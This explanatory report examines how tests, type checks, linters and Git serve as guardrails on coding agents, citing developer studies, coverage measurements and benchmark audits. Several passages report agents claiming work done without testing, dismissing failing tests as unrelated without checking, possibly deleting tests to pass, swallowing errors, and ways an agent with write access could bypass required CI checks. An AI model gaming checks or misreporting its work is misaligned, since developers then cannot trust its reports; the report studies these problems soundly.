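# Tests, type checks and version control as developers' guardrails on coding agents

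## How a coding agent works in a project, and what an automatic check can tell a developer

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Two examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A developer types a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing login test", and the agent changes the code, sometimes in many files and without the developer watching each step. Some of its changes are wrong. Developers can limit the damage with automated tests, type checkers, linters and version control, all of which predate coding agents. Tests, type checkers and linters detect certain faults in code, while version control keeps earlier states of the project so that a developer can go back to one.

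### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) describes the software a model needs around it to change a project, and illustrates it with a small agent he built called Ark. Ark's central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the program sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and a record of everything the agent has done so far. The model responds by requesting one tool, which may list the files in a folder, read a file, search for words or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the record and starts the next pass. It has to send the whole record every time because the model retains nothing between requests. The loop ends when the model requests a tool named "finish". If the loop reaches a fixed number of passes first, Ark stops with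 an error. With the model gpt-5.4-mini, Ark solved 8 of 10 maintenance tasks, though Valente put the tasks together himself.

Ark hands over all its changes at once when it finishes. Commercial agents edit files as they go, so that they can run the project's checks on their edits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent might handle the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Codex follows the same cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the program appends each command's output to the text it sends back to the model, and that one user request can set off hundreds of commands.

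For a developer, the most important part of the loop is how it stops. In Codex, it stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The model generates this message like any other text, and the loop does not check it against the files. Ark's system prompt instructs the model to run the tests when the task is to fix behaviour or confirm a change, but the 18-line loop does not require a successful test run before finishing. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for Claude Code users, the agent stops when the work "looks done", and that appearance is the only signal if the agent has no check to run. The developer then has to find every mistake by eye.

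### Tests, and a discount that is wrong at every price but one

Suppose that an online shop wants to take 10% off its prices, and that a developer asks an agent for a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) to do it. The agent writes this:

```python
def sale_price(price):
    return price - 10
```

The function takes off a flat $10. The correct last line would be `return price * 0.9`.

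A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected one. The line that states the expected result is the assertion. Here is a test for the discount, with its assertion on the second line:

```python
def test_sale_price():
    assert sale_price(100) == 90
```

A project's test suite is all of its automated tests, run together, and a passing run is one in which no test fails. If this one test is the whole suite, the agent's function gets a passing run, because 100 − 10 is 90. This is a false pass, meaning a passing run on wrong code. A second test, which expects 180 for a price of $200, fails because the function returns 190.

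| Price | 10% off (wanted) | $10 off (what the agent wrote) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $4.50 | −$5 |
| $50 | $45 | $40 |
| $100 | $90 | $90 |
| $200 | $180 | $190 |

The two formulas agree only where *p* − 10 = 0.9*p*, that is, at *p* = 100. The single test happens to use that price, so both the wrong function and the right one pass. This coincidence is less unlikely than it looks, because a person or an agent who wants an example of a 10% discount will naturally pick $100 to keep the arithmetic easy.

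A passing run therefore shows only that the code gave the stated results for the inputs in the tests. It doesn't show what the code does with other inputs, so a developer has to judge whether the tested ones are representative. A failing test shows only that the code and the assertion disagree, and either could be wrong. If the shop had wanted a flat $10 off, the function would be right and the test at $200 would be wrong. Somebody has to decide what the correct answer is before a test can check for it. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, states more generally that no check can establish correctness if the human never clearly specified what they wanted.

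Tests can also reveal a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and no longer does. If the shop's function was right last month and an agent rewrites it today, the developer can run the old tests to look for regressions. This requires no new tests, as long as the old ones cover the affected behaviour.

### Type checkers and linters

A type checker checks, without running the code, that a program uses each value according to its declared type, such as number or text. If a developer declares that `sale_price` takes a number and returns a number, the type checker reports any place in the project that passes it text instead. It doesn't report the flat $10, since a number minus ten is still a number.

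A linter checks source code against a list of rules on style, likely errors or structure. Typical rules forbid unused variables or functions above a certain length. Some linters also have a rule against unexplained numbers, which could flag the 10 in the agent's function but would also flag the 0.9 in the correct function. With both kinds of tool, a developer or an agent can add a suppression, which is a comment or setting that tells the tool to ignore a problem.

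*Harness engineering for coding agent users* classes tests, type checkers and linters as "computational" controls. They run in milliseconds to seconds and are deterministic, meaning that the same code gives the same result each time. The article contrasts them with reviews by a second language model, which take longer, cost more and can vary from run to run, but can make some judgements about meaning. Computational controls reliably find structural problems such as duplicated code or missing tests. Neither kind of control reliably catches a misunderstood instruction, such as a flat $10 in place of 10%. A test can catch that mistake, as the one at $200 does, but only if whoever wrote it understood the instruction correctly.

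### Version control: undoing what a check has found

Version control is software that records the successive states of a project. Nearly all of the work discussed here uses Git. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project in Git. According to Git's manual, each commit represents the whole project at that moment, although Git stores only a link to the existing copy of any file that has not changed. A diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes, which Git can work out by comparing two states. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) traces much of the confusion about Git to people mixing up the two. A developer reads the diff to see what an agent did and, if the result is bad, can return the project to an earlier commit, which is called a rollback.

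Git stores the wrong discount the same way it would store the right one. A developer who has committed before every request can discard anything the agent did to the committed files, but may see no reason to after a false pass. If a test fails and nobody saved the last good version, the developer knows that something is wrong but cannot restore that version. According to Git's manual, a committed snapshot is very difficult to lose, while uncommitted changes are easy to lose. Some agent tools guard against this loss by automatically taking checkpoints, which are snapshots kept apart from the project's commits.

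Rollback also covers less than people may expect, because it restores only files. If the shop has already used the new function, restoring the old one does not refund the customers who paid $190 for a $200 item. Claude Code's checkpoints likewise cannot undo what an agent does to databases or other remote systems, according to Anthropic's description of the tool. So it matters whether a check reports the fault before or after the change leaves the developer's machine.

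### A check as feedback, and a check as a gate

Developers can use the same check in two ways, the first of which is as feedback to the agent. For example, the agent runs the suite with both discount tests, and the program adds the report that 190 is not 180 to the record it sends to the model on the next pass. The model may well then replace the subtraction with a multiplication, in which case the developer never sees the first attempt. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* argues for this use on the basis of timing. Developers traditionally learn that code is broken minutes later from a server, days later from a tester or weeks later from customers, whereas a check inside the agent's session reports the problem while the agent is still working.

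However, feedback from a check doesn't force the model to fix the code. The model may misread the output, end its turn with a test still failing, or change the test instead of the function. Writing "always run the tests" in the project's instruction file, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session, doesn't guarantee that the model will run them. Anthropic calls such instructions advisory.

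When a check acts as a gate, a program outside the model decides whether a change goes through, whatever the agent writes about it. Claude Code offers a modest version called the Stop hook, a script that runs the check when the agent is about to end its turn and blocks the turn from ending if the check fails. After eight blocks in a row, though, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. So even with this gate, a developer who comes back to a finished session cannot assume that the tests pass just because the agent stopped.

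Checks can be enforced more strictly when an individual's work enters the code that a team shares. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing with Coding Agents* that an agent's work in collaborative projects usually arrives as a pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before someone merges it, that is, adds it to the shared code. Many teams also have continuous integration (CI), a server that runs the checks on every proposed change. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a project's administrators can require some of those checks to pass before a change can be merged.

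GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several ways a change can get past required checks. A required check that the server skipped counts as satisfied, and by default the rules do not bind administrators. Any person or program with permission to write to the project can set the result of a check, unless an administrator has specified which application the result must come from. An agent that works with a developer's own access rights may therefore be able to bypass the checks, and a team has to change settings to prevent this. Teams can also require a pull request to include the latest shared code before it is merged. Without that requirement, two changes can each pass their checks separately but fail when combined.

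*Harness engineering for coding agent users* recommends running fast checks alongside the agent, then running them again on the server after the merge, together with slower ones. Repeating a check makes it harder to skip but no better at catching errors. If the suite has only the test at $100, the code passes for the agent and again on the server, GitHub permits the merge, and the shop overcharges for everything above $100.

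### Tools built for human mistakes

Programmers developed these tools to protect themselves from each other's mistakes and their own. According to Trunk Based Development's *Continuous Integration (CI)*, developers of a compensation system at the car maker Chrysler were practising continuous integration in 1996. Fowler described the practice in a 2000 article with Matt Foemmel and rewrote the article in 2006. The term originally referred more to a team habit than to a server. *Continuous Integration* (2024), on Fowler's website, still defines it as every team member merging their changes at least daily, with an automated build, including tests, to verify each merge.

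Automatic checks supplemented what human developers already brought to the work. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* lists several of these contributions, including working in small steps, remembering which conventions matter to the organisation, and knowing whose name is on the commit. An agent has no comparable stake or memory, so developers have to rely on the checks more than the checks' designers intended.

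This became common only recently. Earlier AI assistants completed lines of code and left developers to run the checks, whereas agents run test frameworks and version control themselves. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) write in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* that agents moved from research prototypes to mainstream use with the introduction of Claude Code in February 2025; OpenAI's command-line version of Codex followed in April. They add that reliability rose markedly in November 2025 with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and that this sped up adoption. Robbes and colleagues, cited by Milanese and colleagues, found traces of a coding agent, such as a bot account or a line naming the agent as co-author, in 22% to 29% of some 128,000 active GitHub projects by February 2026. The count leaves out projects whose developers used an agent without leaving a trace.

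## What developers say and do: evidence from observations, interviews and surveys

A bot account in a project's history is evidence that an agent worked there, but it doesn't show whether the developer then ran the tests, read the diff or merged the change unread. To learn that, researchers have to watch developers or ask them. Four research groups have done so and published their results, though none set out to study tests or version control specifically.

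For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers over video calls between August and October 2025. Each developer spent 45 minutes working with an agent on their own tasks while thinking aloud. In the same months, the researchers sent a written survey to 4,141 GitHub users who had been active in AI-related projects, and analysed 99 of the replies. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Ververs and colleagues first analysed what four well-known early adopters published about their work in 2025. They then ran a survey from 4 August to 15 September 2026 to see whether a wider group split work with agents in the same way. They kept the answers of 242 people, 171 of whom used coding agents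 at least monthly. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced agent users before designing their own agent.

### Thirteen developers at work

The observed sessions are the best evidence here because they capture what developers did rather than what they remember doing. Huang and colleagues noted how each participant verified the agent's code and whether they read the diffs.

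| How the developer verified the agent's code | Developers | Of these, also read the diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Tried out the program's interface by hand | 5 | 2 |
| Ran tests from the command line | 5 | 5 |
| Read the diffs only | 2 | 2 |
| Had no agent-written code to verify | 1 | – |

Fewer than half ran tests, and nobody who ran them relied on them alone. The three developers who did not necessarily read the agent's code were all working outside their own field, on a login system, a dashboard tutorial and an object-detection interface. They monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior, and two of them rejected software packages that the agent tried to install. These three had the least protection, because clicking through a screen tries a few inputs once and gives the developer nothing to rerun after the agent's next change.

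Five of the 13 developers tested more systematically when they used agents. One, who was building a programming interface, had the agent write tests for every change to keep to test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code that has to pass it. Others still tested by hand where automation is awkward, as with user interfaces, a database and an application running on a remote machine. Huang and colleagues use "testing" loosely. Among the developers who supervised their agents by testing, they list three who, according to the record of how each participant verified code, tried out the interface by hand and ran no tests from the command line. The five who tested more systematically therefore did not necessarily run a test suite more often. The study also had no sessions in which the same developers worked without agents, so it could not measure the increase.

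The written survey adds less on this subject than its size suggests, because none of its questions mention tests or version control, and respondents who wrote about either did so unprompted. One found the agent very good at fixing a bug when it was pointed to a specific failing test. Among respondents who mentioned writing tests, 19 thought it a suitable job for an agent and 2 did not. Respondents also thought, by 23 to 5, that agents were unsuited to producing code that needs no changes or verification afterwards.

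### Reading the test results in place of the code

Developers in the interviews seemed less careful. They often left verification to the test suite, and one of them, P03, took a passing run to mean that the agent "did the job". Dhanorkar and colleagues list this among four rules of thumb that developers use to get through reviews, and they state it as a guarantee that code is correct if it passes its tests. That is false as a general claim, as the flat $10 discount showed, but the interviewees had reasons for relying on it. They found code they had not written slow to read, there was a lot of it, and each time they asked the agent to fix something they had to review the whole change again, since the agent might have altered other places too.

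P11 complained of this repeated reviewing. To get around it, P11 agrees on test cases with the agent, then tells it to run them and show the results, because bad code is easier to spot from the results than by going through the code. If the tests are right, a failing run is a good reason to send the code back unread, but a passing run is a much weaker reason to accept it unread. P11 does not seem to accept passing code unread consistently. Elsewhere in the interview, P11 describes opening the diff and going through it file by file, as in a review of a colleague's work. Taken together, the two statements suggest that P11 uses tests to reject bad drafts with little effort and reads what is left, a sensible division of labour that does not treat a passing run as proof.

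P08 argues that if the code builds and passes every test, nobody needs to look at it, and developers can treat the source folder as a "complete black box". When requirements change, they would update the tests and let the agent regenerate everything. P08's conditions are that humans review the tests and are "100% responsible" for them, whoever wrote them, and that the tests capture everything the product manager or designer wants.

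P08's argument depends on the tests capturing everything, but a test suite tries only some inputs. Other interviewees pointed out that experienced developers also consider security, performance and ease of maintenance without being told to, and if the code is a black box, the agent decides whatever the tests leave out. P08 was speaking hypothetically ("If that can be guaranteed"), not describing current practice. P08 also did not mention that a human's review of the tests is only useful if the agent cannot change them afterwards.

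Some participants in the study worked differently. P17 reads and approves every line of code that belongs to a larger system, because colleagues make decisions that depend on P17 knowing how it works. P01, who builds many prototypes, is content to let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

Few of the shortcuts that interviewees described turned up in the observed sessions. People probably read diffs more carefully when researchers are watching, and 45 minutes is not long enough to get tired of reading them. The samples also differ. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and the researchers deliberately chose heavy users. They did not count how many of the 17 treated passing tests as proof. An interview study this small can show that the habit exists and how people justify it, but not how common it is.

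Developers who review agents' code don't fully trust review to catch bugs either. Shukla and colleagues asked 21 agent users, almost all with at least eight years of programming experience, what worried them. The most common answer, from 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. These answers measure worry, not how often such bugs occur, and they concern bugs that a human reader misses, with or without tests. Still, 11 of the 21 wanted the agent to consult them only at key milestones, which means letting it do a good deal of work between checks.

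### Four early adopters on tests and linters

The four early adopters wrote about their methods in far more detail than any survey respondent. Ververs and colleagues chose Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger, Mitchell Hashimoto and Simon Willison because each had a reputation as an engineer before coding agents existed, reported failures as well as successes, and declared no ties to companies selling the tools.

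Willison has the strictest standard of proof. He says developers should first check by hand that the code works, then add an automated test that fails if the change is removed, because a test that passes either way is no evidence about the change. One of his projects has 1,500 tests, and he reports that Claude Code is good at running the relevant ones as it works and the whole suite at the end. He warns that without tests, an agent may report that something works when it has never tried it.

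Steinberger and Ronacher both think that agents write poor tests. Steinberger still has the agent write them in the same session as the feature, because doing so nearly always reveals a problem. He admits to reading little of the code himself, whereas Ronacher reads every line. Ronacher found agents more useful for test infrastructure than for writing tests. He had one move his whole test suite to a new way of testing against a database in an hour, a job he would have expected to be quite complicated.

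Linters hardly appear anywhere else in the 2025 evidence. Willison lists linters and type checkers among the tools that agents will use if a project provides them. Steinberger urges his readers to have a linter block commits through a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically, in this case before it saves a commit. According to the researchers' table, none of the 13 observed developers verified code with a linter or type checker. That may be because code editors commonly run both in the background, so neither the developer nor an observer would think to mention them.

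### Small steps and going back

In the observed sessions, developers limited the damage from mistakes mainly by asking for little at a time. Huang and colleagues counted the steps the agent carried out for each prompt. Developers' averages ranged from 1.0 to 5.0, with a median of 1.8. Two participants had written plans of about 70 steps, but neither had the agent carry out more than six at once. A small request usually produces a small diff, which is quicker to read and easier to discard. Steinberger links a change's "blast radius" to version control. He says that when several large changes are under way at once, a developer can no longer commit each one separately, and resetting becomes much harder if something goes wrong.

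Yet only four of the 112 people who took part in the sessions and the survey, two from each, mentioned using version control to make rollback easier. The true number may be higher, because nobody asked about it and someone who has committed code every working day for ten years may not think of it as a technique for handling agents. The low count does suggest that prompts, plans and reading come to mind more readily than rollback when developers describe how they keep agents under control.

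Early adopters openly disagree about reverting agents' changes. Steinberger writes, "I basically never revert or use checkpointing", and asks the agent to change whatever he dislikes, although he has his agents make small commits. Hashimoto reverts an agent's bug fix if he doesn't understand it, and he once discarded a whole piece of agent-written code that worked but took the wrong approach. Because he doesn't wait for a failing test, he has a chance of undoing wrong code even when the tests wrongly pass, provided that he reads the code.

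### What had changed by the summer of 2026

All the observations, interviews and blog posts with known dates come from 2025, and most are from before the rise in reliability that November. Huang and colleagues themselves expect that better tools have since reduced the need to read code line by line, though not the need for human supervision. The 2026 survey is the one source that can test this. Ververs and colleagues listed activities and asked who should do each, on a five-point scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". These are the agent users' answers to the items closest to testing and review:

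| Activity | Only or mainly the human | About equally | Only or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an implementation and checking it with tests, linters or type checkers | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Judging that a change is correct and ready to ship, beyond what tests show | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
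| Splitting work into chunks that a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Most agent users, then, want the agent to run the checks and a human to decide which checks are good enough. This resembles how the four early adopters worked in 2025, and P08's condition that humans be responsible for the tests. People who did not use agents gave humans more of the work, with 59% assigning writing and checking the code to the human and only 21% to the agent.

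In 2025, the early adopters split up the work themselves. In 2026, users on average described this as a job they shared with the agent, and Ververs and colleagues attribute the change to agents having become better at planning. The median of 1.8 steps per prompt may therefore be out of date. If the agent now decides how large the pieces are, it also decides how much code a developer has to read or discard at a time.

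The 2026 survey has no item on who should commit, how often, or who should restore an earlier state. The closest item is about judging whether a change is ready to ship, but a developer can keep that judgement while leaving every commit to the agent, as Steinberger did with his small commits.

The figures on testing also need careful handling. The item on checks combines writing the code with checking it, and tests with linters and type checkers, so a developer who wants the agent to write the code but prefers to run the tests personally has no way to say so. The researchers asked who *should* do the work, not who does it. They then compared the responses with their own estimates, based on the blog posts, of how four experts would have answered a year earlier. Because the two groups are different people, agreement may mean that little has changed, or that ordinary users have since adopted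 the experts' habits.

Respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Average answers from Germany and elsewhere differed by at most about a third of a point on the five-point scale. This suggests that the large German share did not skew the results much, but people with a strong interest in agents are still more likely to fill in a survey about them. The same bias applies to the 99 respondents of 2025, who came from AI projects. Still, groups recruited in such different ways agree that a human should make the final decision, so this view is unlikely to be limited to one company or circle of friends. They agree much less on whether that human has to read the code.

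No 2026 study asked whether developers still accept a passing run instead of reading the code, but one comment that Ververs and colleagues collected suggests that some do. The commenter says that reading an agent's code soon gets dull, and that they end up approving it like someone signing "a contract where the machine says it works".

### No reports of test tampering

None of the four studies reports a developer catching an agent tampering with tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention the related problem of reward hacking, in which an AI system reaches the right output for the wrong reasons, but only when reviewing other people's research. Among the early adopters, Ronacher comes closest when he complains that agents tend to swallow errors, meaning they write code that catches an error and carries on without reporting it. Such code can make a test pass when it should fail, but he doesn't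 connect it with tests, and an agent can write it without changing any.

The lack of reports of test tampering is weak evidence that it was rare. The surveys included no question about it, and the developers most exposed to it are poorly placed to notice. Someone who reads the test results but not the code sees the same passing run whether the agent fixed the function or loosened the assertion.

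## Running the existing tests after every change

Many projects already have a test suite, and a developer can tell the agent to run it after each change so that the agent finds some of its mistakes before anyone else has to. How well this works depends largely on whether the tests run the changed lines, and often they do not.

### The edit-and-test loop

Take the shop's discount function again, which subtracts $10 where it should take off 10%. The suite has one test at $100 and one at $200. The agent writes the function and runs the suite with pytest, a common testing tool for Python, which prints something like this:

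```
>   assert sale_price(200) == 180
E   assert 190 == 180
E    +  where 190 = sale_price(200)
1 failed, 1 passed
```

After reading this output, the model replaces the subtraction with a multiplication and runs the tests again. Both pass, and the agent stops.

Real tasks usually take more rounds. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted the test runs in 7,745 published logs of agents fixing bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, with averages from 2 to 19 depending on the pairing of agent and model. Runs late in a session passed more often than early ones. With the agent OpenHands and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% of runs passed in the first third of a session and 72% in the last third. Some of that rise is real progress, and some occurs because an agent that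 stops when its tests pass always ends on a pass.

### What a failure message is good for

The pytest output above contains the input, the expected result and the actual result. Together they suggest that the code subtracts a fixed 10 from 200 instead of 10%. If the output were only "1 failed", the model would have to reread the code and guess. How developers write a test affects how much detail pytest prints. The assertion `sale_price(200) == 180` makes pytest print both numbers, whereas a test that stores the comparison in a variable and asserts the variable prints only `assert False`.

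Test output often doesn't point an agent to the fault. Lin and colleagues looked at 164 test runs that Claude Code made before its first edit, on bugs that it went on to fix. In 80 of them, the output pointed to the fault, for example with a file path or a line number. The other 84 produced setup errors, such as a missing package, or messages too general to use.

A wrong failure message does more harm than a vague one. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) had one language model write web applications and another try them out and report failures. When Qwen3.5 did the testing, it reported failures in 56.2% of test runs, some of them caused by its own mistakes in operating the application. The coding agent had five rounds to repair each feature, and it abandoned 48.8% of the features after using up those rounds. With Anthropic's Sonnet as the tester, reported failures fell to 21.3% of test runs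 and abandoned features to 12.1%. A fixed test suite misreports less often than a language model does, so these rates don't apply to ordinary projects, but an agent can still waste rounds on working code when a test fails for the wrong reason.

### Slow tests and flaky tests

An agent that runs the tests after every change has to wait for them each time. If the suite takes ten minutes, nine rounds add up to an hour and a half. The test output also costs money, because the program sends the whole record of the session to the model again on each pass. In a controlled experiment by Lin and colleagues, Claude Code took 1,028 seconds per bug on one set of 100 bugs when it could run tests freely, and 531 seconds when it could not. It also had to process more than twice as much text when it could run them freely.

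Flaky tests cause a different problem. They pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed the code, for instance because they depend on the time of day. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites earlier research in which 2–16% of the test failures in large projects were flaky. Even rare false failures become likely when an agent runs the tests repeatedly. If each of 100 tests fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs, a single run of the suite has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and nine runs have a 59% chance of at least one. The agent may respond by "fixing" correct code.

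A coding agent can't easily recognise a flaky test by reading it. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without special training struggled to identify flaky tests this way. Rerunning the test without editing anything is more informative, since a test that fails and then passes on the same code is flaky by definition.

An agent that knows some test failures mean nothing can easily dismiss the rest. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to build software features in two to ten stages. At 367 stages, an agent finished although its last test run had failed. In 321 of them, it said that the failure was unrelated to its work or older than its change, but it had run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of those. Some of the other 298 explanations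 may well have been right, but the agents hadn't checked them. A developer can supply the missing evidence by running the test suite before the agent starts and noting which tests already fail.

### A few tests or all of them

While the agent is still working on the discount, it only needs to run the two discount tests, which finish quickly and produce little output. Before it stops, it should run the full suite, because other code may depend on the function. A test of the checkout page might fail because the page expects whole dollars and the new function returns $4.50. Claude Code already works this way, according to Willison. If the full suite takes an hour, the developer can leave it to the CI server, but will find out about any regression later.

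Running all the existing tests checks for regressions, which are fairly uncommon. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 11.1% of all attempts broke existing behaviour, but only 3.3% of the attempts whose new feature worked did so. Still, a regression in a distant part of the program is the fault a developer is least likely to notice by trying out the new feature.

### Why a passing run so often comes too early

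In the same experiment, a passing test run was only a weak sign that new behaviour worked. After each stage, the researchers ran held-out tests that the agents could not see. In 73.8% of stages, the last run of the tests the agent had chosen passed. The new behaviour passed the held-out tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the last run failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two rates were nearly the same, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

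Lin and colleagues found something similar for bug fixes. They gave three agents the same 200 SWE-bench bugs, in two sets of 100, once with permission to run tests and once without. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 64% of one set and 67% of the other with tests, and 63% and 64% without. Codex, using GPT-5.2, fixed 73% and 75% with tests, and 74% and 73% without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

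This doesn't show that tests are useless to an agent. The bugs are old and public, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some of them. A model that can reproduce a fix from memory doesn't need a test. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with an older open model, but it fixed at most 17% of the bugs under any of the rules, so a difference between the rules would be hard to detect.

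In their analysis of the failures, at least one of Claude Code's test runs had passed in 81% of the unfixed bugs where it had tested its edit. For Codex, the share was 100%. Users typically report bugs that the existing tests don't catch, because the developers would have found the others first. So the existing tests can pass whether or not the bug is fixed. They can reveal that the agent broke something else, but somebody has to write a new test to check the fix.

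### Diff coverage

Tests can only find a fault in a line that they run. Diff coverage measures how far they get:

*diff coverage = added executable lines that at least one test runs ÷ all added executable lines*

If a change adds 40 executable lines and the tests run 24 of them, its diff coverage is 24/40, or 60%. Comments and blank lines don't count. When a change spans several files, the usual method is to total the lines across files before dividing. If the tests run 10 of 10 lines in one file and 14 of 30 in another, diff coverage is 60%. Averaging the two files' percentages would overstate it as 73%.

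The 16 lines that no test runs could contain any fault at all. Suppose that the agent adds the two middle lines of this function:

```python
def sale_price(price):
    if price < 0:
        raise ValueEror("price is negative")
    return price * 0.9
```

The tests at $100 and $200 run the `if` line but never the `raise` line, so the diff coverage is 50%. `ValueError` is misspelt. Python looks the name up only when it reaches that line, so both tests pass, and the mistake surfaces when a negative price turns up. (A linter can find this particular mistake without running anything.)

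A line that the tests do run can also be wrong. A test that calls `sale_price(200)` and asserts nothing will run the `return` line and pass whatever number comes back, unless the program crashes. A test with an assertion may also miss the bug, as happened with the flat $10 discount at a price of $100. High diff coverage is therefore only a weak reason to trust a passing run, though low diff coverage is a good reason to distrust one.

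### How much of agents' code the tests run

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured this on real projects. They took 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents from a public collection, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Codex opened almost three quarters of the Java and Python pull requests in that collection, so the results describe Codex more than the other agents.

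Of these pull requests, 4,387 changed the program itself rather than only its tests. Just under half of them (49.6%) also added or edited tests, and the rest relied only on whatever tests the project already had.

To find out what those tests covered, the researchers ran each project's whole suite on the merged pull requests and recorded which added lines it executed. Where an agent had changed tests, they ran the suite again without those changes and counted the difference in coverage as the agent's contribution. Many projects failed to build, which left 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests.

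| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Added executable lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| The same share in the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| **Pull requests in which the agent also changed tests** | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of these pull requests with any gain | 35.9% | 22.5% |

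In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the added lines. An agent making these changes could run the suite after every edit and see it pass each time without testing any of the lines it added. Low coverage is partly unavoidable, because the existing tests were written before any new functions were added. In the pull requests where agents also changed tests, existing Java tests ran 74.8% of the added lines in bug fixes and 39.7% in new features. In Python, the figures were 36.4% and 18.3%. Running the existing tests is therefore a better safeguard for bug fixes than for new features.

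The agents' own tests raised average diff coverage, but most of the gain came from a minority of pull requests. Among Java pull requests that added features, diff coverage rose from 39.7% to 87.0%, although there were only 17 of them. Three quarters of the Python pull requests with no gain did add tests, but those tests ran code other than the lines the agent had just written.

Error handling was the most consistent gap in test coverage. In Java, tests missed 86.0% of the added lines in blocks that catch errors, and in Python 81.0%, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines, compared with 1,356 for Python. They also missed most of the lines that raise an error, like the misspelt one above. To run such lines, a test has to cause a failure on purpose, for example by cutting off a network connection, and few tests do. Ronacher complains that agents write code that swallows errors, and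 a test suite is unlikely to expose this habit because it rarely runs that part of a program.

In 41 of the 64 Java pull requests with test changes, diff coverage did not rise. Some already had full coverage, but in the rest agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. Dipongkor and colleagues did not establish why. Deleting a test is proper if the change removes the feature it checked, but deleting it to get a passing run is test tampering. With so few pull requests, one or two large clean-ups could also account for most of the deletions.

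The coverage figures have limits. The Java projects that the researchers could build were much smaller than the rest, with a median of 29,000 lines of code against 102,000. The figures also exclude unmerged pull requests, which may have been worse.

### Tests that fail correct code

A failing test can be wrong too. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers had screened for faulty tests in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had tests or descriptions so flawed that the problem was extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

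In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task did not. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type declarations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name failed before any assertion ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description requested. One description covered a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

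OpenAI picked problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full 500 if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems were flawed, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the advice after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions, and others passed incomplete ones.

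Over-strict tests are probably less of a problem for developers than for these benchmarks, because an agent in an ordinary project can usually open the test file and see that it needs a function called `get_annotation`. The agents on SWE-bench could not. But some tests are themselves wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests from real projects with a spelling mistake in the expected output, which an agent would have to reproduce to pass. If an agent starts making strange edits to satisfy one test, the developer should read that test before reading more of the code.

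### Would the maintainers merge it?

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared project, look at more than test results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It had four maintainers of three well-known Python projects review 296 changes by AI agents without telling them who had written each one. All the changes that counted towards the main result had passed the SWE-bench tests, which include tests for regressions.

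The maintainers would have refused roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for reviewers' inconsistency. To estimate that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%.

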